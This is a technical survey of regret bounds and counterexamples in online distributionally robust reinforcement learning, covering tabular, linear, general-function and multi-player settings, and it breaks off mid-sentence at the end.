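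The factor also grows without bound as ρ tends to zero, although the problem then approaches the ordinary, non-robust one. This growth must come from a weakness in the analysis at small radii.

In the regularised version, engineers fix β, so the expectation cannot fall below e^(−H/β). The bound from He and colleagues therefore requires no minimum probability, but it contains the factor β · e^(H/β) instead. For H = 30, this factor is about 82 at β = 30, 620 at β = 6.6 and 10 trillion at β = 1. It is smallest at β = H and grows roughly in proportion to β when β is much larger, even though such a high penalty makes the problem almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

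### Why a larger radius can raise or lower the bound

He and colleagues point out that OPROVI-TV's regret bound falls as ρ grows, while ORBIT's bound for TV sets rises because the visitation ratio C_vr increases. If training reaches a state with probability 0.01, increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the ratio for that state from 11 to 31 and ORBIT's bound by about two thirds.

The bounds differ because OPROVI-TV's setting guarantees a zero-value state, where no decision matters. Without one, the adversary may move the extra probability to states where decisions matter. The bound for the linear-model algorithm in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Liu, Wang and Xu, contains the same factor min(1/ρ, H) as OPROVI-TV's bound.

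Actual regret need not follow C_vr. In the two-state example, regret first rises and then falls as ρ grows, although C_vr is infinite for every positive ρ. ORBIT also does not use the fact that robust values under TV differ by at most 1/ρ, so a better analysis might remove part of the increase.

For constrained KL sets, the bound contains both C_vr and the factor 1/ρ. For a single next state with training probability 0.000001, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the ratio from about 12,000 to 22,000, but the bound falls by about a third because 1/ρ halves.

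### A claim that no such condition is needed

Ghosh and colleagues claim guarantees for chi-square and KL sets that require neither fail-states nor a limit on C_vr. They first called their algorithm RVI-f, then renamed it f-ORVIT in *ORVIT*, the version published at AAAI 2026. The algorithm follows OPROVI-TV's scheme, with upper and lower robust values and, for chi-square sets, a variance-based bonus.

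Up to logarithmic factors, the claimed regret bounds are

- chi-square: H² · √((1 + ρ) · SAK)
- KL: H² · √(exp(2H²) · SAK / (P_min · ρ²)).

The corresponding numbers of single transitions are H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² and H⁵ · exp(2H²) · SA/(P_min · ρ² · ε²). *ORVIT* describes the results as free of additional assumptions, although the KL theorem assumes a positive P_min. This assumption excludes almost nothing, because a finite set of states always has a smallest positive probability, but a small P_min weakens the bound. The algorithm has a practical advantage over ORBIT here because it takes the smallest probability in its bonus from the data.

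Ghosh and colleagues also count as an advantage that their algorithm, unlike ORBIT, needs no extra optimisation routine. But their algorithm uses the same worst-case expectation over the uncertainty set for every state and action, which requires a search over the dual variable to compute.

The claimed chi-square bound grows only with √A, which appears to contradict a result of He and colleagues. They show that, for each of the three distances, every algorithm has expected regret of at least order 2^A · √K in some environments with C_vr = 2^(2A). Their construction uses a critical state that is exponentially rare in training but has a constant probability in the worst case.

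### What one rare decision costs

Neither paper contains the following calculation, which explains much of the disagreement. Suppose one transition leads to a critical state with probability p in training and q in the worst case, and the learner must choose among A actions there. In K episodes it visits the state about pK times and can try each action pK/A times. With that much data, it cannot reliably detect differences in reward below about √(A/(pK)). If it makes an error of that size in every episode, it loses q times that amount on average, so its total regret is about

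K · q · √(A/(pK)) = √((q²/p) · AK).

The difficulty therefore depends on q²/p, while the state's visitation ratio is q/p. Both are 1 for a decision that the learner faces in every episode. The table uses p = 0.000001, ρ = 0.1 and the inflated probabilities calculated earlier.

| | TV | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability q | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00032 |
| Visitation ratio q/p | 100,000 | 12,000 | 320 |
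| Difficulty q²/p | 10,000 | 140 | 0.1 |

Under TV, the rare decision needs about 10,000 times as many episodes as a decision the learner faces every time, and under KL it needs 140 times as many. Under chi-square it needs fewer, even though C_vr is at least 320. As p tends to zero, q²/p grows without bound for TV and KL but approaches ρ for chi-square.

The definition of chi-square divergence explains the difference. Expanding the square gives

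Σ_s′ q(s′)² / P(s′) = 1 + D(q ‖ P) ≤ 1 + ρ,

so for a single transition, the difficulties of all next states add up to at most 1 + ρ. The regret from decisions in all S next states is then at most of order √((1 + ρ) · SAK). This is the chi-square bound of *ORVIT* without its powers of H, so for a single transition the claim is sound.

### The radius behind the hard instance

The hard instance of He and colleagues can exist for chi-square sets because their lemma does not fix the radius. Suppose a single transition leads to the critical state and the adversary raises its probability to one half. With ten actions, C_vr is 2^20, or about a million, so the training probability is about one in 2 million. The radius needed for this shift is about

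- 0.5 for TV
- 6.6 for KL
- 520,000 for chi-square.

The radius grows in proportion to the number of actions for KL and exponentially, roughly as 1/p, for chi-square. At a radius of 520,000, the factor √(1 + ρ) in the chi-square bound is about 720, the same order as the factor of 2^10 = 1,024 in the lower bound. The two results are therefore compatible when a single transition leads to the critical state.

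### Rare states return in longer episodes

A chi-square adversary can shift the transition probabilities at every step, and each step can contribute a factor of 1 + ρ. After n transitions, the sum of q²/d over all states can reach (1 + ρ)^n, where q is the probability of being in a state in the worst case and d is the probability in training. Over 30 transitions, this limit is 1.3 at ρ = 0.01, 17 at ρ = 0.1 and about a billion at ρ = 1. The chi-square bound contains only one factor of 1 + ρ for the whole episode.

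An example constructed to test the bound shows that the multiplied factors can cause real regret. A robot rolls down a ramp, and at each of 60 steps its brakes catch with probability ½ in the simulator, whatever it does. If they catch, the robot is safe and receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode. If they fail at all 60 steps, it must choose between two escape lanes, one that saves it with probability 0.9 and one that saves it with probability 0.5. It receives nothing if it crashes. The example has two versions, which differ in which lane is better.

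Take a chi-square set with ρ = 1. Working backwards:

1. In the escape lanes, the adversary lowers the probability of 0.9 to 0.6 and the probability of 0.5 to 0.
2. Rolling on is therefore worth at most 0.6 and being safe is worth 1, so the adversary wants the brakes to fail.
3. Raising the probability of failure from ½ to 1 uses a divergence of ½ · (2 − 1)² + ½ · (0 − 1)² = 1, which the set allows at every step.

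In the worst case, the robot always reaches the escape lanes. Its robust value is 0.6 if it picks the better lane and 0 if it picks the other. In the simulator, it reaches the lanes with probability 2^(−60), or about once in 10^18 episodes.

After 10^16 episodes, the learner has a 99% chance of still having no data on the lanes. Its expected regret, averaged over the two versions, is almost 3 × 10^15. The example has three states, two actions and 62 steps, so the claimed bound is about 1.3 × 10^12. The logarithmic factor in the proof's last line raises this to roughly 6 × 10^13, still far below the expected regret. No constant can make the bound hold for all episode lengths, because each added braking step doubles the number of episodes the learner needs.

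The chi-square theorem is therefore false as stated. The same argument works for any positive radius ρ if the brakes fail with probability 1/(1 + ρ) in the simulator. At ρ = 0.1, making the lanes equally rare takes 436 braking steps instead of 60. When ρ is at most 1/H, the product of the factors stays below e, so this objection is much weaker.

The example also supports He and colleagues' conclusion that chi-square problems can be exponentially hard. With the radius fixed at 1, C_vr grows as 2^n, where n is the number of braking steps.

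Later conference slides by the same group, *Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026), list the mismatch between training data and the worst case as a key challenge and cite He and colleagues for it. The slides do not discuss how this fits with the earlier chi-square claim.

### Where the chi-square proof breaks down

The main error in the proof that Ghosh and colleagues gave under the paper's earlier title concerns the difference between the upper and lower worst-case values. The proof drops the lower value and replaces the difference with the training average of the upper value. It later treats the resulting excess as random noise that averages out, but the mean of that excess is the training average of the lower value, which is zero or more. If lower values are positive, the sum of these terms grows in proportion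 to K instead of √K.

A correct argument could bound the difference by the average gap between upper and lower values in a worst-case environment. This average is at most √(1 + ρ) times the root mean square of the gap in training. Applying this bound at every transition multiplies the factors of √(1 + ρ), as in the braking example.

Three further problems are easier to see from the algorithm itself.

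**The bonus is too small at small radii.** Every term of the chi-square bonus contains the factor √ρ in both *ORVIT* and the earlier version. But the worst-case formula contains the mean value of the next state, and the sampling error in that mean does not depend on ρ. At ρ = 0 the bonus disappears and the learner only exploits. No fixed constants make the bonus large enough for every small positive ρ.

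**ORVIT's lower value can belong to an action that the policy doesn't take.** OPROVI-TV uses the lower value of the action that the policy takes, while ORVIT uses the highest lower value of any action. In the earlier choice between two actions, a had an upper value of 4.2 and a lower value of 3.8, while b had 4.4 and 2.8. The policy takes b, but ORVIT records a's lower value of 3.8 for the state. The recorded gap is therefore 0.6 (4.4 − 3.8), although the policy may lose as much as 1.4 (4.2 − 2.8) if b's true value is as low as 2.8.

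**The last line of the proof is missing a factor of √K in one term.** The bonus contains a term of order H²S/√N, where N is the number of visits. Summing this term over training paths with the Cauchy-Schwarz step shown for ORBIT gives H³ · S^1.5 · √(AK), ignoring ρ. This is HS times the claimed bound, or 3,000 times for H = 30 steps and S = 100 states.

Using the lower value of the chosen action would fix one of these problems, and a larger bonus would fix another. But no change to the algorithm can make the theorem true, because in the braking example every algorithm lacks the necessary data.

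### The claimed lower bounds

*ORVIT* calls its chi-square result near-optimal because it also claims a lower bound of the same order, H² · √((1 + ρ) · SAK). At ρ = 0, this would mean that regret in ordinary reinforcement learning must be at least of order H² · √(SAK). But UCBVI achieves H^1.5 · √(SAK) for large K, as Ghosh and colleagues themselves report. Measured in single transitions, the claimed minimum at ρ = 0 is H⁵SA/ε², but H⁴SA/ε² are enough, so the lower bound is too high by a factor of H.

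The proof sketch does not support the dependence on S either. Every environment in it has three states, so the sketch cannot show that regret grows with the number of states. S is instead the number of environments in the family, and √S also multiplies one of the rewards.

The factor 1 + ρ is easier to justify, but with a different training probability for the critical state than the sketch uses. The sketch sets it to ½, so q²/p cannot exceed 2 however large ρ becomes. If it were 1/(1 + ρ), the adversary could raise the state's probability to 1, and q²/p would equal 1 + ρ.

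For KL, the theorem and the paper's comparison table disagree. The denominator under the square root is (1 − P_min) · ρ² in the theorem and P_min · ρ² in the table. At P_min = 0.000001, the regret in the table is 1,000 times larger. The proof sketch matches the theorem, since it gives the critical state a training probability of 1 − P_min. That state is common in training, so the example cannot show that rare states cause the difficulty. Both versions also grow without limit as ρ tends to zero, which cannot be right because the problem then approaches the ordinary one. The sketch mentions an "appropriate range" for the radius, but the theorem does not give one.

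### Is the exponential KL factor necessary?

When episodes have ten steps (H = 10), exp(2H²) is about 7 × 10^86. The most that any learner could lose is HK. With S = 100, A = 4, ρ = 0.1 and P_min = 0.01, the KL bound in *ORVIT* becomes smaller than this only after about 3 × 10^95 episodes.

*ORVIT* argues that the exponential factor and the dependence on P_min are not artefacts of the proof but reflect the real difficulty of protecting against an adversary that moves probability to very rare states. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier version, in which Ghosh and colleagues wrote that rarely visited states do not affect KL sets. The paper also cites a KL result for fixed datasets that contains e^H, but for ten steps e^H is about 22,000, which does not justify a factor of 10^86. The paper's own lower bound contains no exponential factor.

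ORBIT's KL regret bound is much smaller than ORVIT's, even without a separate assumption about C_vr. He et al. note that their upper bounds need the visitation ratio only for deterministic policies. Under such a policy, training reaches each possible state at step h with probability at least P_min^(h−1), and a KL adversary cannot reach any other state. C_vr is therefore at most P_min^(−(H−1)), which is 10^18 for ten steps and P_min = 0.01. Even at this upper limit, ORBIT's bound is smaller by a factor of about 10^32.

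The braking example disproves the chi-square bound but usually not the KL bound, because exp(2H²) is usually larger than the number of episodes that a rare path requires. The exponential factor becomes too small only when P_min falls below roughly e^(−2H), which is about one in 500 million for ten steps.

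## Large state spaces and several players

OPROVI-TV and ORBIT keep a separate count for every combination of state, action and step, and their bonuses shrink only when the learner returns to the same combination. A robot that measures its position and speed to several decimal places may never return to exactly the same state, so almost every count stays at 0 or 1. Rounding the measurements helps little, because four measurements with 100 levels each still give 100 million states. With two actions, 30 steps, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the main term of OPROVI-TV's bound is then about 180 trillion episodes.

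The learner therefore has to apply what it observes in one state to others. Liu and Xu published the first algorithm for interactive robust learning that does this with a guarantee, using linear models. Later papers improved their bound, replaced the linear models with general function classes, and extended the method to games.

### Transitions built from shared factors

In the linear model, engineers describe each state-action pair by d known features φ_1(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a), which are non-negative and add up to 1. The features are the weights of a mixture:

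P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · μ_{h,i}(s′).

The distributions μ_{h,i}, or factors, are unknown, but all states and actions share them. The learner can therefore use every transition to learn about all state-action pairs that use the same factors. The reward is a known linear function of the features.

The model is restrictive because each factor is a distribution over actual next states, not over movements relative to the current state. If some action leads to a position with certainty, one factor must put all its probability on that position. Modeling a robot that can move with certainty to each of 1,000 positions therefore requires at least 1,000 factors.

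The d-rectangular uncertainty set, which Liu and Xu took from work on fixed datasets, lets the adversary shift each factor separately by up to ρ in total variation (TV) distance. The features stay fixed. Suppose an action gives weight ½ to a factor that always leads to a state worth 1 and weight ½ to a factor that always leads to a state worth 0.5. There is also a fail-state, worth 0. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of each factor to the fail-state, and the action is worth

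½ × 0.9 × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675.

An ordinary TV uncertainty set for this state and action would let the adversary take all 0.1 of the probability from the state worth 1, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The worst-case value over the d-rectangular set is never lower than over the ordinary one, because shifting every factor by at most ρ shifts their mixture by at most ρ.

The robust Bellman equation still holds. Since the weights are non-negative, the worst shift of a factor is the same for every action that uses it, so the adversary loses nothing by choosing one shift per factor. With a fail-state, the robust Q-value is the reward plus Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · ν_i, where

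ν_i = max over η in [0, H] of { E_{μ_i}[min(V, η)] − ρη }.

This is the short TV dual form from earlier, applied to one factor at a time. The robust Q-value is therefore linear in the features, so the learner needs only d numbers per step to describe it.

### Least squares in place of counts

Liu and Xu's algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, estimates these numbers by regression. For a fixed cut-off η, the expected value of min(V, η) at the next state is linear in the features, and its coefficients are the expectations under the d factors. At each step, working backwards, the algorithm

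1. fits these coefficients by ridge regression on all earlier transitions, with min(V(s′), η) as the target
2. finds the best cut-off η for each factor separately, which gives the estimates of ν_1, …, ν_d
3. adds a bonus to the estimated Q-values and sets the value of the fail-state to zero.

The learner then follows the policy with the highest inflated values for one episode. In place of visit counts, it keeps the matrix

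Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the feature vectors of past visits at that step. If every state-action pair has its own feature, Λ is diagonal and its entries are the visit counts plus λ.

Ordinary linear algorithms use a bonus proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is small when the learner has often seen similar feature vectors. DR-LSVI-UCB uses

β · Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · √((Λ⁻¹)_ii),

with β of order dH. It needs a larger bonus because each factor has its own cut-off, so errors in two coefficients need not cancel even if the data determine their sum precisely.

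Suppose the learner has seen only the feature vector (½, ½), and λ = 1. The table shows the two bonuses for that vector, without their multipliers.

| Visits | Ordinary bonus | Robust bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.714 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.707 |

The robust bonus never falls below 0.707 unless the learner also sees other combinations of the two features.

The design works for TV because the TV dual is linear in the capped values. For a Kullback-Leibler (KL) set, the learner would have to fit exp(−V/ν) and then take a logarithm. Liu and Xu warn that this could multiply the error by a factor of order e^H at each step, or e^(H²) over an episode. For a chi-square set, they give corresponding factors of H per step and H^H per episode.

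### A fail-state is not enough

Liu and Xu assume a fail-state to reduce computation, since the learner then doesn't have to search a huge state space for the lowest value. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* adds a statistical reason for the assumption. It rewrites the two-state counterexample as a pair of linear models and shows that, without further assumptions, every algorithm loses at least order ρH per episode in one of them.

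In the linear model, a fail-state alone doesn't guarantee that learning is possible. Both papers also assume that the feature vectors cover all directions under every policy π and at every step, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of E_π[φφᵀ] is always at least some fixed κ > 0. *Upper and Lower Bounds* calls this assumption necessary for its proof and leaves open whether it can be relaxed.

A small example constructed for this comparison shows that it can't simply be dropped. An episode has two steps and always starts in the same state. Action a has weight ½ on each of factors 1 and 2, and action b uses only factor 3. In training, a leads to the state worth 1 or the state worth 0.5, with equal probability. Action b leads to the state worth 1 with probability 0.76 and otherwise to the fail-state. Two versions fit this description:

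- Factor 1 always leads to the state worth 1 and factor 2 always to the state worth 0.5.
- Factors 1 and 2 both lead to either state with probability ½.

| Robust value at ρ = 0.1 | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.675 | 0.66 |
| Second version | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The better action differs between the two versions, but the training data are the same because the learner only sees factors 1 and 2 mixed in equal parts. Whatever the learner does, its expected loss is at least 0.006 per episode in one of the versions, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K. An ordinary total variation (TV) uncertainty set would avoid the problem, because action a would be worth 0.65 in both versions.

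The coverage assumption rules this example out, but it also removes most of the exploration problem. If every policy covers all features, even a learner that never explores on purpose collects the data it needs. The assumption is also hard to meet. When all episodes start in the same state, a deterministic policy produces a single feature vector at step 1, which covers at most one direction. Liu and Xu's simulated test problem has four features and a fixed starting state, so it violates the assumption.

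Liu and Xu prove a bound without this assumption for the case where each state-action pair has its own feature, since no two factors are then mixed. Their bound is about H⁴S³A³/ε² episodes, far more than the bound for OPROVI-TV.

### Weighting observations by their reliability

Under the coverage assumption, and with κ of order 1/d, the largest order possible, DR-LSVI-UCB has an average regret per episode of order d²H²/√K. *Upper and Lower Bounds* improves this with the algorithm We-DRIVE-U, which weights each past observation by the inverse of an estimated variance, so transitions with predictable outcomes count for more in the regression.

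Like OPROVI-TV, We-DRIVE-U uses upper and lower robust values to estimate the variance of the optimal robust value, with an allowance for the gap between them. It prevents upper values from rising and lower values from falling between updates, so a variance bound from an early episode remains valid later. The weights eventually reflect the narrow range of robust values under TV, which is why the bound contains the factor min(H, 1/ρ).

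We-DRIVE-U also recomputes its policy only when the determinant of the weighted version of Λ has doubled since the last update at some step. The determinant measures how much information the learner has across all feature directions combined, so small amounts of repetitive data don't trigger an update.

| | DR-LSVI-UCB | We-DRIVE-U |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus multiplier β | dH | √d |
| Average regret, large K | d²H²/√K | dH · min(H, 1/ρ)/√K |
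| Policy changes | K | dH · ln(1 + H²K) |
| Searches for a cut-off | dK | 2d²H · ln(1 + H²K) |

The table leaves out constants and, in its first two rows, logarithmic factors. With 10 features, 30 steps and a million episodes, We-DRIVE-U changes its policy at most about 6,200 times. This matters if each change needs approval or a safety check.

The improved regret holds only for very large K, because the full bound also contains the term d¹⁵H¹³/K. For 10 features, 30 steps and ρ = 0.1, this term is larger than the leading one until K reaches about 10⁶¹. For smaller K, the theorem is of little use for comparing the two algorithms.

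The paper also proves that, for ρ up to ¾, every algorithm has average regret of at least order d√H · min(H, 1/ρ)/√K in some linear model. We-DRIVE-U's leading term is therefore within a factor of √H of the best possible.

### Learning the cut-off as a function

Linear models need features that engineers choose in advance. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) instead let the learner choose from an arbitrary class F of candidate Q-functions, such as all neural networks of a given shape.

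Their first problem is the dual form. A learner with a table can search for the best cut-off η for each state and action separately. If no state repeats, the learner has only one next state per pair and would treat that outcome as certain. The action in the earlier example leads to states worth 10 and 4 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With ρ = 0.1, a search based on a single next state worth v returns 0.9v, which averages 7.38. The correct worst case is 7.2, so the learner would be too optimistic however many such samples it averaged.

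Ghosh and colleagues replace the separate searches with one function g(s, a) that predicts the cut-off. For TV sets with a fail-state, the learner chooses g from a class G to minimise the average over its data of

(g(s, a) − V(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ) · g(s, a).

The minus sign before the second term follows the paper's pseudocode. The printed formula has a plus sign, which would make every worst-case value zero. In the example, the best constant is g = 10. It gives an average of 0.3 × 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.2, which is the negative of the worst-case value, 7.2.

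If G contained every function, minimising the true expected loss would give the best cut-off for every pair at once, because each pair contributes its own term. With finite data, G must be small enough that g can't fit each outcome exactly, as it does in the single-sample calculation. The same idea applies to KL and chi-square sets, with a different loss and, in the general form, two dual variables.

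The algorithm, RFL-φ, explores using sets of functions instead of bonuses. Before each episode, it keeps every candidate Q-function that nearly satisfies the robust Bellman equation on the data so far. It then picks the one with the highest value at the starting state and follows that function's greedy policy. As it collects more data, it eliminates overoptimistic candidates.

The neural-network version in the same paper is a different algorithm from RFL-φ. It explores with the ε-greedy rule, and its pseudocode trains g to bring the loss near zero rather than minimize it. It then adds this loss to the ordinary next-state value. With the slack parameter at zero, a perfectly trained g would cancel the robust correction and leave ordinary Q-learning. Results from this version therefore cannot confirm the theory of RFL-φ.

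### The robust Bellman-eluder dimension

Without counts, the analysis needs another measure of how much there is to learn, and Ghosh and colleagues adapt one from ordinary reinforcement learning. The robust Bellman residual of a candidate Q-function f is the difference between f_h(s, a) and the value that the robust Bellman equation gives for (s, a) with f as the next step's Q-function. The optimal robust Q-function has a residual of zero everywhere.

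Each policy has its own distribution over the states and actions it visits in training at a given step. A distribution μ is ε-dependent on earlier ones μ_1, …, μ_n if every candidate's residual satisfies

|E_μ[residual]| ≤ ε + √(Σ_i E_{μ_i}[residual]²).

A new policy's distribution depends on those of earlier policies if every candidate whose residual averages close to zero under the earlier ones also averages close to zero under the new one. The robust Bellman-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every distribution is independent of those before it, at some scale slightly above ε. It roughly counts how many times a new policy can reveal an error that could not be predicted from earlier data. The dimension is at most of order SA for a table and of order d for linear classes, up to logarithmic factors.

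Writing D for this dimension, the claimed regret for TV sets is of order

H² · min(H, 1/ρ) · √(D · log(|F||G|) · K),

plus an error term ε_dual for the case that G contains no good approximation of the best cut-offs. The theorem adds ε_dual only once, although the lemma behind it allows that error at every step of every episode. The term should be HK · ε_dual. With 30 steps and an error of 0.001, this comes to 0.03 per episode, which more data cannot remove.

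The bound does not explicitly include the number of states, but D and log|F| can depend on it. For a tabular problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 30 steps, at ρ = 0.1, the bound requires 3.6 million times as many episodes as OPROVI-TV's bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The theorem has no visitation ratio or other coverage coefficient. Its remaining assumptions are:

- **Completeness.** If the robust Bellman equation uses any candidate in F, the result is also in F. Enlarging F can break this condition, because each added function brings new results that F must contain.
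- **Good cut-offs in G.** For every candidate and every policy, some function in G must come within ε_dual of the lowest possible loss.
- **No new next states.** The worst case may only use next states that are possible in training. This restricts only TV sets, for which the paper assumes fail-states.

### Where the general bound fails

These assumptions don't address states that are merely rare in training. The proof first bounds the robust regret by residuals averaged over training trajectories, but a policy's worst-case loss depends on residuals along worst-case trajectories.

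The braking example from the previous section shows the consequence for chi-square sets, since a tabular representation satisfies completeness. For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the claimed bound is about 200 billion episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the learner reaches the escape lanes only about once in 10¹⁸ episodes. The same example works for a KL set with ρ = ln 2, which also lets the adversary raise a probability from ½ to 1.

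The KL bound's second fault is that it is proportional to ρ², which implies that the learner needs almost no data when ρ is small, even though the problem is then nearly the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The bound also contradicts the KL lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues list in the same table. With 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and a smallest transition probability of 0.01, the claimed upper bound is 2,500 times smaller than the claimed lower bound.

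For TV sets with fail-states, the first step of the proof is easier to defend, because only fail-states can be more common in the worst case than in training. But the step still has a gap, because the dimension controls average residuals, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. If the adversary removes the states with negative errors, the positive errors remain. In the tabular case, bounds on the error at each state close this gap, but the paper gives no such argument for general function classes.

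Ghosh and colleagues also state a rate for d-rectangular linear models without mentioning the coverage assumption used in the earlier papers. They add that the rate does not mean every such problem can be learned, and the example with actions a and b confirms this.

### Why nature is not just another opponent

In a Markov game, the rewards and the next state depend on the actions of several players. A player who wants a robust policy must guard against both the other players and the shift in the environment. If an opponent wants to minimise the player's reward, treating the opponent and the environment as one adversary may seem natural.

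Suppose two rival robots meet at a crossing, and each picks the left or right corridor without seeing the other's choice. If they pick different corridors, the first robot gets through and earns 1. If they pick the same one, the rival blocks it and earns 1 instead. In training, the first robot can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose its corridor. With a total-variation uncertainty set of radius 0.1, the adversary can make a free corridor fail with probability 0.1, so the guarantee falls to 0.45.

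In the robust Bellman equation, the adversary picks the worst transition for each combination of actions, as if it moved after the players. The rival, however, has to move without knowing the first robot's action. If the adversary also controlled the rival, it could always send the rival into the corridor the first robot had picked. Every policy would then have a calculated value of 0, so the coin toss would no longer rank above always going left.

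Merging the two into a single adversary also fails when the rival optimizes its own robust value. The rival's worst environment is one in which its block fails with probability 0.1, so its guarantee is also 0.45. The two robots' rewards always add up to 1 in training, but their guarantees add up to only 0.9 because each robot has a different worst environment, and a single adversary cannot represent both shifts.

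### An outside opponent or central control

The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper extends OPROVI-TV to two-player games in which the learner controls only the first player. The algorithm, OPROVI-TV-MG, estimates transition probabilities for every combination of state and joint action. It uses these estimates to compute optimistic robust values and solves a small matrix game in each state to find the first player's randomised policy. The opponent may change its policy between episodes.

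The benchmark is the robust Nash value, the best robust value that the first player can guarantee against any opponent. At the crossing this is 0.45. Regret compares it with the first player's robust value against the policies that the opponent actually used. If the lowest robust value in the game is zero, the regret is at most of order

min(H, 1/ρ) · HS · √(ABK),

where A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players. If B is 1, the opponent has no choice and the game becomes an ordinary robust problem. The bound is then larger than OPROVI-TV's by a factor of √(min(H, 1/ρ) · S), or about 32 for 30 steps, 100 states and ρ = 0.1.

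Low regret of this kind doesn't mean the learner has found a safe policy. If the rival always goes left, the first robot can always go right and get a robust value of 0.9. Its regret is then −0.45 per episode, but a rival that adapted to this could reduce the first robot's reward to 0. Online-to-batch conversion relies on nonnegative gaps, so it doesn't apply here.

Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, study a different task, in which one algorithm controls all players during training and looks for an equilibrium. Their target is a robust coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint policy, possibly with coordinated random choices, from which no player can improve its own robust value by switching alone to another policy. The regret is

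max over players i of Σ_k [ best robust value of i against the others' policies in episode k − robust value of i under the joint policy ].

At the crossing, the pair "first robot right, rival left" has a regret of 0.9 per episode by this measure, because the rival earns nothing and could reach a robust value of 0.9 by switching to the right. The first robot does very well in the same episodes. According to Lu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Farhat and colleagues also adds up equilibrium gaps. This measure suits designers who will deploy a whole team of agents, while Lu and colleagues' measure suits someone who faces a competitor.

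### Equilibria with linear models

Robust learning can fail in games for the same reason it can fail with one player. Zheng and Lin construct two two-player games and prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order ρHK in one of them, the same order as in the single-agent result. One can see why by adding a second player, whose actions change nothing, to the two-state counterexample.

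They avoid the problem by assuming that each player's lowest robust value is zero at every step and under every joint policy. The condition, as written, allows the players to have different worst states, as at the crossing, where the first robot's worst outcome is the rival's best. The proposition that explains how the assumption removes support shift has ρ where it should have 1 − ρ. As printed, it would give 0.4 instead of 7.2 for the action that leads to states worth 10 and 4.

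Their algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, combines the d-rectangular model with a separate radius and bonus for each player. Its features describe the state and the joint action, so the bound depends on d but not on the number of joint actions, which would be 1,024 for five players with four actions each. The regret is of order

dH · min(H, 1/min_i ρ_i) · √K,

so the player with the smallest radius determines the rate. With 30 steps and radii of 0.1 and 0.02, the middle factor is 30, although it would be 10 if both radii were 0.1.

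A tiny change in the estimated rewards can also move a game to a completely different equilibrium, which makes it hard to bound estimation errors for all possible estimates at once. Zheng and Lin handle this with a subroutine, Find-CCE, that selects the equilibrium in each state.

The bound also requires a condition on the features and transitions. Some condition of this kind is necessary because a game in which only one player's actions matter can contain the earlier choice between a and b, where a fail-state was not enough.

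Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to allow only very small shifts. Zheng and Lin report that an earlier online method by Ma and colleagues (2023) requires each radius to be at most the larger of ε/(SH²) and p_min/H, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. With 100 states, 30 steps, ε = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01, the largest radius allowed is about 0.0003, far too small to cover a floor where the probability of wheel slip is 0.1 higher than in the simulator.

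## Strategies that do not rely on exploration bonuses

The algorithms described so far collect their own data, exploring by raising the estimated value of rarely tried actions. Other methods assume that a good exploratory policy already exists, add recorded data, or use an adversary to push the learner into states it would otherwise miss. One recent method changes how cautious the learner is over time, although it guards against a different kind of uncertainty.

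### Robust Q-learning with a given behaviour policy

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, separate the policy that collects the data from the policy that the algorithm learns. A fixed behaviour policy acts in the training environment in one long run, and the learner updates a table of Q-values after every transition. The uncertainty set is a contamination set, which contains every distribution of the form

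(1 − ρ) · P + ρ · q,

where P is the training distribution and q is any distribution over next states. The adversary does most damage by putting all of q on the lowest-valued state.

Wang and Zou write their algorithm for costs. For rewards, the form that *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, a transition from s to s′ under action a leads to the update

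Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ(1 − ρ) · V(s′) + γρ · min_x V(x) ],

where V(s) = max_a Q(s, a), α is the step size and γ the discount factor.

One observed next state per update is enough because the worst case is linear in P. In the earlier example, an action led to states worth 10 and 4 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a third state was worth 0. At ρ = 0.1, the next-state part of the update averages 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38 before discounting, which equals the worst case over the contamination set. The worst case over a total variation (TV) set of the same radius is 7.2. The TV set is more conservative because it contains the contamination set and so gives the adversary more choice. Wang and Zou prove this containment but wrongly call the TV set "less conservative".

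As with a total variation set, the term containing the lowest value raises all Q-values equally, so it does not affect which action is best. The optimal robust policy is therefore the optimal policy for the training environment with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ), which is 0.855 when γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1. A contamination set of uniform radius makes a policy cautious only by giving less weight to later rewards, and an ordinary learner with the lower discount factor would find the same policy.

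The impossibility result still holds under this simplification. In the two-state example with ρ = 0.1, the contamination adversary also sends the learner to the bad state with probability 0.1. The robust value is 2.791 if the learner takes the right action there and 2.728 if it takes the wrong one, and training still provides no data on which action is right.

### What the behaviour policy has to do

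Wang and Zou exclude such cases by assuming that the behaviour policy makes the training environment uniformly ergodic, which means that the distribution over states soon stops depending on the starting state. Their error bound also requires the policy to keep returning to every state-action pair. Let μ_min be the long-run share of time that it spends on the pair it tries least. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the time the run takes to settle, the number of transitions needed is of order

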